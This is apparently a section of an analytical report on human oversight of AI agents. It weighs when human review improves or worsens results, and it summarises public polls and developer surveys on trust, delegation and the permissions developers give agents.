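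Complacency is harder to prove outside the laboratory. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Reviewers also left fewer comments as they gained experience, while approval of changes written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains this. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and if the agents had improved, approving more and commenting less would be a reasonable response.

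Making agents' work easier to read may not raise *d* either. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Under the rule, this is still an improvement, because lower *c* with the same *d* makes review more worthwhile. The extra confidence could undo some of that gain if it leads people to check less.

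### When a person makes a better system worse

A reviewer can also reject or spoil a correct result. Suppose she catches 30% of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 60% of the time, her review raises accuracy to 69%. If it is right 90% of the time, the same review lowers accuracy to 88.5%, because she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

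*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (*g* = −0.54), but it beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46).

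In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, combining people with an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, compared with the AI alone. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's help. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

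Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI and drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although that is a correlation and the experiments varied widely.

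People and AI also tend to fail at the same things. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave difficult questions to online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The majority of participants got about half of the questions right, but less than a third of those that the AI got wrong. Choosing between the human and AI answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy only slightly, from the AI's 68.9% to 69.3%. When participants saw the AI's two most likely answers to questions where it was unsure, they improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions, not by catching its mistakes.

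These results give strong reason to doubt that a human check always helps, but they don't show that a database agent should act alone. Most of the experiments measured average performance, which counts every error about the same. If the developer wrongly rejects a good change, the shop may lose an hour, but if she approves a bad one, it may close for a day. A reviewer who lowers accuracy can therefore still save money, especially if she can block a change and send it back but can't rewrite it.

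### When refusing autonomy is a mistake

Refusing autonomy is a mistake when the review is more of a burden than the errors it prevents, as with the help pages. It can also be a mistake when the alternative is a person who does the job worse. Pollsters have put this choice to the public, using the example of a medical AI proven to be more accurate. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians gained little from using a model that did better alone, though written cases leave out much of a doctor's job.

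People seem to make this kind of mistake more often as systems improve. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated diagnosis in which people relied more on more reliable systems, but fell further short of the best level of reliance as reliability rose. The same person can trust a good system too little and also check it too carelessly. She may insist on approving every change and then approve most of them without reading, which delays the work and gives little protection.

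Requiring human review holds back more work as AI gets faster. If an agent takes an hour to prepare a change and the developer takes 15 minutes to review it, review adds a quarter to the agent's time. If the agent takes one minute, review accounts for 15 of the 16 minutes. Once checking work takes far more resources than producing it, the capacity to check limits how much gets done, as *NOVA* (2026) shows for AI systems that search for new knowledge.

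A queue of unreviewed work also raises *c*. Suppose each database change earns the shop $100 and the agent proposes more of them than the developer can review. Each review then costs her $20 of time plus the $100 that a change waiting in the queue would have earned. With *c* at $120, the threshold falls from 99.95% to 99.7%, even though the agent is no more accurate. The developer may also read less carefully because of the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear people down until review becomes a reflex.

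Cheaper AI can also reduce the cost of checking. If a second agent could check the help pages for 20 cents and catch 80% of errors, the threshold for leaving them unchecked would rise from 50% to 99.5%. The developer could then check only the doubtful cases herself. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy of this kind has two thresholds: accept the output if the cheap check scores it high enough, reject it if the score is low enough, and use the expensive check in between. This works only if the cheap check can tell good changes from bad ones. A second agent built on the same model may miss the same errors as the first, and then *d*, the share of errors it catches, could be far below 80%.

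## What the general public says

People disagree about how capable AI is, so a poll on whether they would let a capable AI act alone can specify its capability in the question. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, and then asked what they would prefer to rely on. Most (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% chose a human alone, and 3% chose the AI alone.

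The interviewers dialled random phone numbers in March and reached 1,397 adults, a probability sample in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. Polls of a website's readers can produce similar percentages, but they have no meaningful margin of error. Opinion was also unusually uniform, with no more than 5% choosing the AI alone in any age group, party, income bracket or level of education.

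### When the AI is better by assumption

The answers show that most people would still want a human involved even if they believed an AI was more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, also sees in them the lack of trust found in the rest of the poll. That interpretation is harder to defend, because respondents gave up nothing by choosing both the AI and the human. The question included no fee for the human's time and no wait for an appointment.

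When human review takes no extra time or money, it is worth having as long as the human catches any errors. A respondent who thinks the AI is right 99.9% of the time and one who thinks it is right 60% of the time should both choose a human and an AI together, so we can't tell from their answers which of them trusts the AI more. Adding a person to a more accurate AI can lower accuracy, but few respondents would know this, and the question compared the AI only with a human, not with a human and an AI together.

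Respondents may also have cared about things other than accuracy. A patient might want a doctor to explain the scan, or someone to hold responsible if the reading is wrong. Some respondents may not have believed the premise.

The people who chose a single reader are more revealing, since they turned down having both even though it had no stated drawback. More than four in five of them picked the human, whom the question had just described as less accurate. In households with incomes under $50,000, 20% wanted a human alone, compared with 8% to 10% in richer households. A better question would attach a drawback to human review, for example by offering the AI's result today or a result checked by a radiologist in three weeks.

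The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people would take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule. 80% would not, and 15% would. The question didn't specify how good the AI was at managing, so the answers don't separate doubts about its ability from objections to being managed by AI. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people much more willing. White-collar workers were far more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their jobs (49% against 18%), but 88% of white-collar workers refused an AI supervisor, compared with 81% of blue-collar workers, a gap small enough to be chance. Still, an office worker who has AI draft her reports is in charge of it, which she would not be with an AI supervisor.

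People who feel they know more about AI trust it more, up to a point, and also worry about it more:

| How much respondents felt they knew about AI | Trust its information most or almost all of the time | Trust it hardly ever | Very concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A good amount | 26% | 20% | 39% |
| Just some | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| Hardly anything | 12% | 44% | 31% |

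Only about 200 people were in the top row, so its percentages could be off by eight or nine points, but the difference in concern between the top and bottom rows is too large to dismiss. The pattern makes sense if people judge different things when they report trust in information and concern about AI. For example, 64% of those who felt they knew a great deal thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Most of the others in the latter group said they didn't know enough to judge.

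People rated their own knowledge, and those alarmed by AI may read more about it. The table therefore doesn't show that learning about AI causes trust or alarm.

### Who would hand over which tasks

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, also assumed a capable AI, but let people choose how much of the work to give it. Their survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each of the 289 participants, all American adults who had used AI, rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question, which began "If an AI system could do this task for you completely", was how much of the task the person would want it to do.

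People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%. Most of the other ratings were "a moderate amount" or "a lot". The answers depended heavily on the task. For communication tasks such as translation, 25% wanted the AI to do everything, as did 21% for travel. For mental health and emotional support, only 10% wanted the AI to do everything, and 32% wanted it to do nothing. Personal finance divided people in a way that an average would not show, with 17% wanting to hand over the whole task and 19% wanting to hand over none of it.

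Wheeler and colleagues then estimated which other answers were associated with wanting more automation, on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). The figures below adjust for the other factors in the model, including age, income and general attitude to AI.

| Difference between two respondents | Difference in preferred automation |
|---|---|
| One point more trust in the AI agent to do the task | +0.47 |
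| One point more wish for the AI to lead in a joint effort | +0.20 |
| Has used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
| One point more expected saving of money | +0.07 |
| One point more worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.08 |

Trust was by far the strongest predictor of how much of a task people wanted AI to do. If two people differ only in that one trusts an AI two points more on the five-point scale, the more trusting person would want it to do about one step more of a job such as booking a holiday, for instance "a lot" instead of "a moderate amount". In a second version of the model, each extra point of trust tripled the odds of choosing a higher level of automation.

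This is less surprising than it sounds, because someone who says she trusts an agent to complete a task has nearly said that she would let it. Wanting the AI to take the lead is even closer to the outcome it is supposed to predict. The trust question also didn't repeat the assumption that the AI could do the whole task, so some people who gave low ratings may have doubted the AI's ability.

People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling also wanted less automation, even after controlling for trust, though these effects were smaller. Greater accuracy would not remove this worry, because a person who likes planning her holidays has a reason to keep doing it however good the agent is.

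Several factors did not predict preferences once Wheeler and colleagues had adjusted for the others. These included concern about privacy, expected extra expense, and whether the task affected the person's identity or the well-being of people close to them. But if someone distrusts a financial agent because it would see her bank records, a model that holds trust constant will hide much of the effect of privacy. General attitude to AI also made no clear difference. Knowing whether people like AI seems to add little once one knows whether they trust it with the particular task, which supports Everett and colleagues' preference for asking "Trust which AI to do what?"

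### Doing the work and having the last word

People who wanted the AI to do at least part of a task could also describe how it should do it. Wheeler and colleagues sorted 2,156 of these descriptions by what people asked for. In 66% of them, people wanted help or guidance, and in 48% they wanted the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished work. A quarter asked for both within a single task.

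Wheeler and colleagues distinguish how much of the work the AI does (execution) from who can approve or overrule it (authority). Two participants would hand over nearly all the work but keep different amounts of authority. One wanted an AI to find a time for an appointment and settle it with the other party, but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The other wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof that it had done so, so the agent could act without prior approval.

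The evidence that people generally want to keep authority is weaker than these examples suggest. Only 8.8% of the descriptions contained an explicit request for review, approval or the final decision. The question was open-ended, so others may have taken a right of veto for granted or not thought about it. Wheeler and colleagues asked for ratings of how much the AI should lead and how much collaboration the task needed, but not of authority. Asking directly who should approve the last step would have given clearer evidence.

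The levels also don't carry over to the whole country. Wheeler and colleagues recruited through their own networks and Prolific, a paid-survey website. About 62% of their participants had a positive attitude to AI, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. In the Quinnipiac sample, 45% felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 35% were excited about it. The public as a whole would probably hand over less to AI, although the contrast between holidays and mental health may well remain.

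### Doubts about ability

The pollsters and researchers cited so far asked people to assume that the AI is capable. Without that assumption, many people doubt that it is. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens around the start of April and asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now, and how it will compare in ten years. Each respondent rated 15 of 22 tasks. The table shows results for a selection of the tasks.

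| Task | At least as good as professionals now | Worse now | Not sure | At least as good in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 19% | 14% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 24% | 23% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 38% | 18% | 49% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 54% | 16% | 42% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 48% | 24% | 34% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 58% | 19% | 25% |
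| Judging court cases | 20% | 57% | 23% | 26% |

Low perceived capability largely explains why people don't want AI to do the tasks near the bottom of the table. If most people think AI decides court cases worse than judges do, that is reason enough for them to want it kept out of the courtroom. They also don't expect AI to improve much. Driving shows the largest expected improvement in the table, but fewer than half expect AI to match professional drivers in a decade.

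YouGov also asked the same people how much they trust AI to do four things. It found that 47% trust it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, 38% to create original ideas, 32% to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical decisions. In a February poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 35% trusted AI at least a fair amount when the question named no task. This is between the figures for accurate information and ethical decisions, as one might expect if some respondents were thinking of accuracy and others of ethics.

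People's low trust in AI to make ethical decisions could simply reflect a low opinion of its ability at ethics. Ethics is the only subject on both of YouGov's lists, and 23% trust AI to make ethical decisions while 22% think it is at least as good as professionals at making complex ones. The gap between 47% and 23% therefore doesn't necessarily show that people think AI is able but unprincipled.

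*Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (CBS News, 2026) describes a survey in which YouGov asked 2,500 adults in March what they would be comfortable having AI do for them, rather than whether they trusted it. They tended to be comfortable with impersonal or boring jobs, such as proofreading and searching online, and less comfortable with medical diagnoses, taxes, finances and driving taxis. Age made only a slight difference.

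CBS News attributes this difference in comfort to how directly the task affects the person, which fits the idea that people grant AI less autonomy when an error would hurt them more. But the tasks also differ in how easily people can check the work. A person can easily check a proofread letter before sending it, but not a taxi's driving from the back seat. People may also think AI is better at spelling than at tax law. The survey can't separate these explanations because the higher-stakes tasks are also harder to check, and people may be more likely to doubt AI's ability to do them.

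### What two totals can prove

Comparing the share of people who think AI is capable with the share who trust it doesn't show whether the same people hold both views. In the YouGov poll, 30% think AI drives at least as well as professionals. In a February survey of 5,119 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car, while 28% would be not too comfortable and 43% not at all comfortable. The 30% and 23% are close, but the people who think AI can drive well may not be the ones willing to be driven by it.

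If everyone who is comfortable also thinks AI drives well, then only 7% of people think it drives well but are still uncomfortable. If most of the comfortable people instead think AI drives badly, the figure could be as high as 30%. The totals are consistent with anything in between, and the YouGov figure's 3.8-point margin of error makes even the 7% uncertain.

YouGov found that 22% think AI is already better than professionals at diagnosing medical conditions, but only 3% in the Quinnipiac poll would rely on a more accurate AI alone to read a scan. If both figures hold for the same population, at least 19% of Americans rate AI above the professionals and would still want a human involved. This estimate is rough because the pollsters asked different people and reading scans is only one part of diagnosis, but it would take a large error to bring it to zero.

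None of these polls shows directly whether people who think AI is more capable also trust it more. YouGov asked the same people about both, but its tables break down the answers to each question by age, party and other characteristics, not by answers to the other question. The Quinnipiac scan question and the main question from Wheeler and colleagues come closer in one respect. They ask every respondent to assume the same level of ability, so differences between answers must come from something else or from respondents not believing the assumption. Wheeler and colleagues do link trust and the wish for automation within the same respondents.

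CBS News also reports that people who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it to analyse intelligence. This suggests that some people are more reluctant than others to allow AI across very different uses. But both answers are about permission, so they don't show whether a low opinion of AI's ability is the reason.

Public support for military AI also depends heavily on whether the AI would replace a person. YouGov found that 3% of respondents trust military AI systems more than military leaders to make decisions about deadly force, 53% trust the leaders more and 16% trust both equally. Yet 36% in the Quinnipiac University Poll supported the military using AI to select targets. Many of these supporters presumably imagine an officer making the final decision, although neither question mentioned one.

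### Differences between countries

The largest international study of these attitudes is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and region, but half of all respondents had a university education, a higher share than in most of these countries.

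Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 66% of people in the study use AI regularly. The school's release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that more than half are unwilling to trust it. Because both figures come from the same sample, at least 16% of people in the study must use AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

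Use and trust have also moved in opposite directions. In the 17 countries that the researchers first surveyed in late 2022, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67% by the second survey. Meanwhile, people in most of these countries came to see AI as less trustworthy and were less willing to rely on it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that people learned from experience about AI's limitations as well as its benefits. That is plausible, but ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so people may also have been judging a different kind of system the second time.

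The researchers also modelled which factors are associated with a person's trust in AI. The strongest was what they call the institutional pathway, which combines confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI with the belief that laws and safeguards are adequate. The benefits people expected from AI came second. Four in five people also said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurances such as reliability monitoring, human oversight or independent checks. Capability still matters, but these findings suggest that a company could greatly improve its model and many people would still not trust it.

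People in emerging economies trusted AI more, used it more and were more likely to consider the safeguards adequate than people in advanced economies, even after adjusting for age and education. The pattern was strongest in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) covers autonomy more directly. EY, which sells AI consulting, surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets and found that 16% had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention in the previous six months. Among all respondents, 10% had let AI agents buy products, 11% had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, 11% had let it manage money or do their banking, and 9% had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. These four figures add up to 41%, well above the overall 16%, so many of the people in that group must have done several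 of these things.

Respondents also chose between an AI that acts by itself, an AI that assists, and no AI at all in a series of everyday situations:

| Situation | AI acts by itself | AI assists | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming loyalty offers or discounts | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Resolving customer service or billing issues | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Home security | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Navigating a motor vehicle | 19% | 58% | 24% |
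| Making financial investments | 14% | 53% | 33% |

An assistant was the most popular choice in all five situations. The share who wanted the AI to act alone was less than half as large for investments as for discounts, but the share who wanted an assistant was larger, so people were rejecting autonomy more than AI itself. The shares who wanted the AI to act alone were also much higher than the 3% who would leave a medical scan to AI alone, as one would expect when a missed tumour may be fatal and a missed discount costs a few dollars.

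In what EY calls pioneer markets, 24% of people had used autonomous AI, compared with 13% in transitional markets and 11% in lagging ones. Part of this gap follows from how EY grouped countries, because the share of people who had used autonomous AI counted for a third of a country's ranking. Also, the samples in India, China, Brazil and Japan represent only people who are online, who are probably more likely to use AI than the rest of the population.

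EY concludes that autonomous AI is spreading faster than many organisations realise, and that companies should prepare to meet the demand. EY advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The 16% figure may still be right, but it relies on respondents' memories and on their own idea of what counts as acting without intervention. They might disagree, for example, about whether a weekly grocery order that repeats automatically counts. Seven in ten respondents also agreed that human oversight remains essential.

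### Opinion during 2026

Americans became more pessimistic about AI between 2025 and early 2026, and their views have been fairly steady since. The share who told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac's second *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 53% in September, a difference well within the margin of error.

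Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people who trusted AI's information most of the time or more barely changed and stood at 21%, even though the expectation of harm rose by 11 points. Over the same period, the share who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports the views of 1,241 members of a probability panel who answered surveys in both February–March and June–July. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so the survey could detect a change in opinion.

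In the summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected a negative impact, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Both measures come from the same respondents, but the causation could run either way. Using AI may reassure people, or people who fear AI may avoid it.

By September, pollsters were asking about AI that acts by itself. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and most want development to slow but not stop. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing it. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can worry about human misuse or autonomous agents without thinking AI is incompetent, and a more capable system could make both worries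 worse.

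## What developers and AI engineers say

Software developers use AI agents more than most people do, and most of them trust AI's output only under certain conditions. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked about this in its annual survey, which it published in October. The question was how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and 14,304 people each chose one answer:

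| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

These conditions resemble the terms in the rule for when to review an agent's work. Nearly half of the developers chose the answer about how easily they can check the output, which matches the rule's term for the effort of verifying it. Another third chose an answer that depends on how much is at stake. None of the answers mentions the AI's capability, so a developer's choice doesn't show how capable she thinks the AI is.

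Developers could pick only one answer, even if they wanted the work to be both easy to check and low-risk, so the table probably understates how many care about each condition. Stack Overflow's commentary describes the 48% as trusting AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks, but the answer they chose doesn't mention risk.

The most popular answer may not describe trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because a developer who checks everything before using it is not very vulnerable. But some of these developers may only skim work they could easily verify, or skip the check when they are busy, because they expect to spot any problem quickly.

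Developers use AI much less on live systems than on code. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones customers depend on. The other 80% aren't necessarily refusing to, since many developers never work on production systems. Some of the 20% may only ask a chatbot to explain an error message.

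The 2025 survey shows more directly where developers draw the line, because it asked what they planned to do as well as what they already did. Stack Overflow (2025) says that 76% don't plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring. That percentage appears to leave out everyone who was open to using AI for all the tasks listed. Converting the published percentages back into numbers of people gives about 65% of those who rated the task:

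| Task (2025) | Already use AI for some or most of it | Plan to | Don't plan to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for answers | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Writing code | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Debugging or fixing code | 40% | 29% | 30% |
| Committing and reviewing code | 20% | 31% | 50% |
| Deployment and monitoring | 10% | 25% | 65% |

Sharland lets an agent write his code but never merge it, and many developers in 2025 set a similar limit. Twice as many developers ruled out using AI to commit and review code as ruled out using it to write code.

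### Why trust did not rise from 31% to 87%

Stack Overflow says that more than 87% of developers now have some level of trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". It got the 87% by adding up the four answers that begin "I trust it", including the one that limits trust to low-risk tasks. In 2025, it had asked a different question, about how much people trusted the *accuracy* of the output, and the answers were degrees of trust and distrust:

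| Answer (2025) | Share |
|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6% |
| Somewhat distrust | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 19.6% |

Of the 33,244 people who answered, 33% trusted AI's accuracy, 46% distrusted it, and the rest were presumably neutral. The 31% in Stack Overflow's comparison matches only the figure for developers with more than ten years' experience, who trusted AI slightly less than those in their first five years (34%).

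A developer who reads every line an AI writes because she often finds mistakes would probably have told Stack Overflow in 2025 that she somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy. In 2026, she could reasonably say that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output. Stack Overflow would count her as having come to trust AI, although her opinion and habits are the same.

Counting only people who trust AI for "many tasks" would turn the rise into a fall, from 33% to 23%. That comparison is no better, because it leaves out people who trust AI a lot but also like to check. The negative answers may be the most comparable. In 2025, 20% highly distrusted AI's accuracy, and in 2026, 12% didn't trust it for most work tasks. Distrust may have fallen a little, but the wording is too different to be sure.

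Stack Overflow also asks how favourable people are towards using AI tools in their work, and it changed that question much less. More than 70% were favourable in 2023 and 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. The unfavourable share rose from 20% to 22% between 2025 and 2026. It would be odd for trust to almost triple while general opinion barely moved. The share who were *very* favourable rose from 23% to 32%, but Stack Overflow had changed the next option from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people to choose "very favorable" instead.

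The respondents may have changed too. Fewer than half as many people answered the trust question in 2026 as in 2025, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow also changed how it identifies professional developers. The sample is self-selected every year. Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users are more likely to take part, and a large sample doesn't correct for that.

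Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI companies access to its archive of programmers' answers, which it advertises as a way to boost "AI performance and trust". The idea that developers are ready to trust AI if they can check its sources suits that business. Readers can still use the published tables to check the commentary.

Google's surveys show how much the answer options affect measured trust. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that studies how software teams work, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report, according to *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025). It asked "how much did you trust the quality of AI-generated output at work?" and offered five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal" (DORA, *Survey Questions*). Google Cloud (2025) reports that 30% had little or no trust, which leaves 70% who trusted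 AI at least somewhat. Stack Overflow's figure for trust that year was 33%.

DORA's survey offered no neutral answer and no way to express distrust, so someone with no strong view would probably choose "somewhat" and count as trusting. That can't explain the whole gap between the DORA and Stack Overflow results, because adding everyone who seems to have been neutral in the Stack Overflow survey would only raise its figure to 54%. The samples also differ, and some people who "somewhat distrust" AI's accuracy might still say they trust its quality "somewhat".

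Between 2024 and 2025, trust in AI rose in DORA's survey but fell in Stack Overflow's. TechTarget (2025) reports that the share of DORA's respondents with little or no trust in AI fell from 39.2% to 30%. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that trust among Stack Overflow's respondents fell from 43% to 33%. TechTarget also reports that 87.9% of DORA's respondents trusted AI at least somewhat in 2024. That figure and the 39.2% add up to more than 100%, so the 87.9% probably includes people who trusted AI "a little".

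Google sells AI models and coding tools, so it benefits when companies believe that almost everyone uses them. The team that develops Solidity, a programming language for smart contracts, has less to gain. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Of the 1,095 people who took the team's 2025 developer survey, 88% used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output. That is almost the same level of distrust as among Stack Overflow's respondents that year, even though an error in a smart contract can be expensive and hard to reverse.

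### How capable developers think AI is

Developers might trust AI conditionally because they don't think it is very good. In 2025, many of them didn't. Stack Overflow asked how well the AI tools they used handled complex tasks, and 33,230 people answered:

| Rating (2025) | Share |
|---|---|
| Very well | 4.4% |
| Good, but not great | 25.2% |
| Neither good nor bad | 14.1% |
| Bad | 22.0% |
| Very poor | 17.6% |
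| Don't use AI for complex tasks, or don't know | 16.8% |

About 30% of respondents rated AI tools as good at complex tasks, and 40% rated them as bad. Stack Overflow wrote in its commentary that the share of professional developers who think the tools struggle with such tasks fell to 29%, but in its own table, 29% of professionals rated the tools as good and 41% rated them as bad.

Low perceived capability can therefore explain much of the caution in 2025, as it can among the public. Developers' complaints also suggest AI's work was slow to check. Two thirds said they had run into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Code that is almost right can take a reviewer an hour, while obviously wrong code takes a few seconds.

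People who used agents in 2025 were more positive, but how positive depended on what Stack Overflow asked them. Among 12,823 people, 69% agreed that agents had increased their productivity, 49% that agents had helped them solve complex problems more effectively, and 38% that agents had improved the quality of their code. Evidently, many found that agents sped up their work without improving it. A survey that asks only about productivity may therefore overstate how highly people rate AI's ability.

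This is a problem for the 2026 surveys, some of which report very high productivity figures. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) surveyed more than 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain, and 91% said that agents had "improved" or "revolutionized" their productivity. Temporal sells software for running long automated processes, including AI agents, and its figure combines people who noticed a slight improvement with people whose jobs have been transformed. METR's first trial, in which programmers mistook a slowdown for a speed-up, is another reason to doubt the figure.

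Opinions of AI's ability have probably still improved. In spring 2026, Stack Overflow ran a smaller "pulse" survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, described in *Agents on a leash*. In that survey, 47% strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy, down from 57% in the 2025 annual survey. Strong concern about security fell from 56% to 44%. Some of the drop may be due to differences in who answered, but the models had also become much better during that year.

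In the 2026 AI Engineering Survey, an annual survey of people who build products with AI, 32% agreed that software engineering is "a solved problem" and 50% disagreed. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, which presents the results, also reports that respondents, who use agents heavily, are often frustrated by problems with the agents' ability and reliability. When asked to choose up to three of their biggest frustrations, 61% chose hallucinations (false statements that the AI presents as fact), 47% chose losing track of the context in the middle of a task, and 37% chose poor reasoning.

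In 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers when they would still turn to another person for help if AI could do most coding tasks. Only 4% thought they wouldn't need people any more. The most common answer, from 75%, was "When I don't trust AI's answers". Stack Overflow presents this as the top reason for needing human developers, but the answer doesn't show how often they expect to distrust the AI. Someone who expects to distrust one answer in 1,000 could still choose it. Two other answers are more informative: 62% would want a person when they had ethical or security concerns about the code, and 61% when they wanted to understand something fully, which better code from the AI wouldn't necessarily help them do.

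### How much freedom they say they give agents

The share of respondents using AI agents at work rose from 31% in the 2025 annual survey to 59% in the 2026 pulse survey, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Yet 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

Those last two percentages are probably shares of the roughly 650 respondents who use agents. Otherwise, more respondents would block unapproved changes (60%) than use agents at all (59%). On that reading, 37% let agents run on autopilot at least some of the time. Developers can do this and still block unapproved changes. For example, a developer could leave an agent working all night on a test copy of the shop's website but require approval before it changed the real one.

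The AI Engineering Survey asked about permissions more precisely. Notion, a maker of workplace software, ran it with the hosting company Vercel and the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, and they collected 1,053 responses between 16 May and 15 June 2026. Among respondents who use agents:

| What agents may do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read only | 10% |
| Make changes with a human in the loop | 65% |
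| Make changes with full autonomy | 25% |

In 2026, 90% of respondents with agents let them make changes, up from 52% a year earlier, but most of that 90% still involve a person. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a talk about the same survey, reports that human approval is the most common method of control, used by 73%, while 60% restrict which tools an agent can use. Fewer (40%) run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach real systems, and 32% run automated tests before an agent acts.

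The survey is especially useful because it asked the same people about the benefits of AI and about their agents' permissions. Most respondents (88%) agreed that they were much more productive than before. According to Yaron, 24% of all respondents let agents make changes without human approval and 5% don't use agents. Even if both groups fall entirely within the 88%, the other 59% of respondents use agents and feel much more productive but don't let agents make changes without approval.

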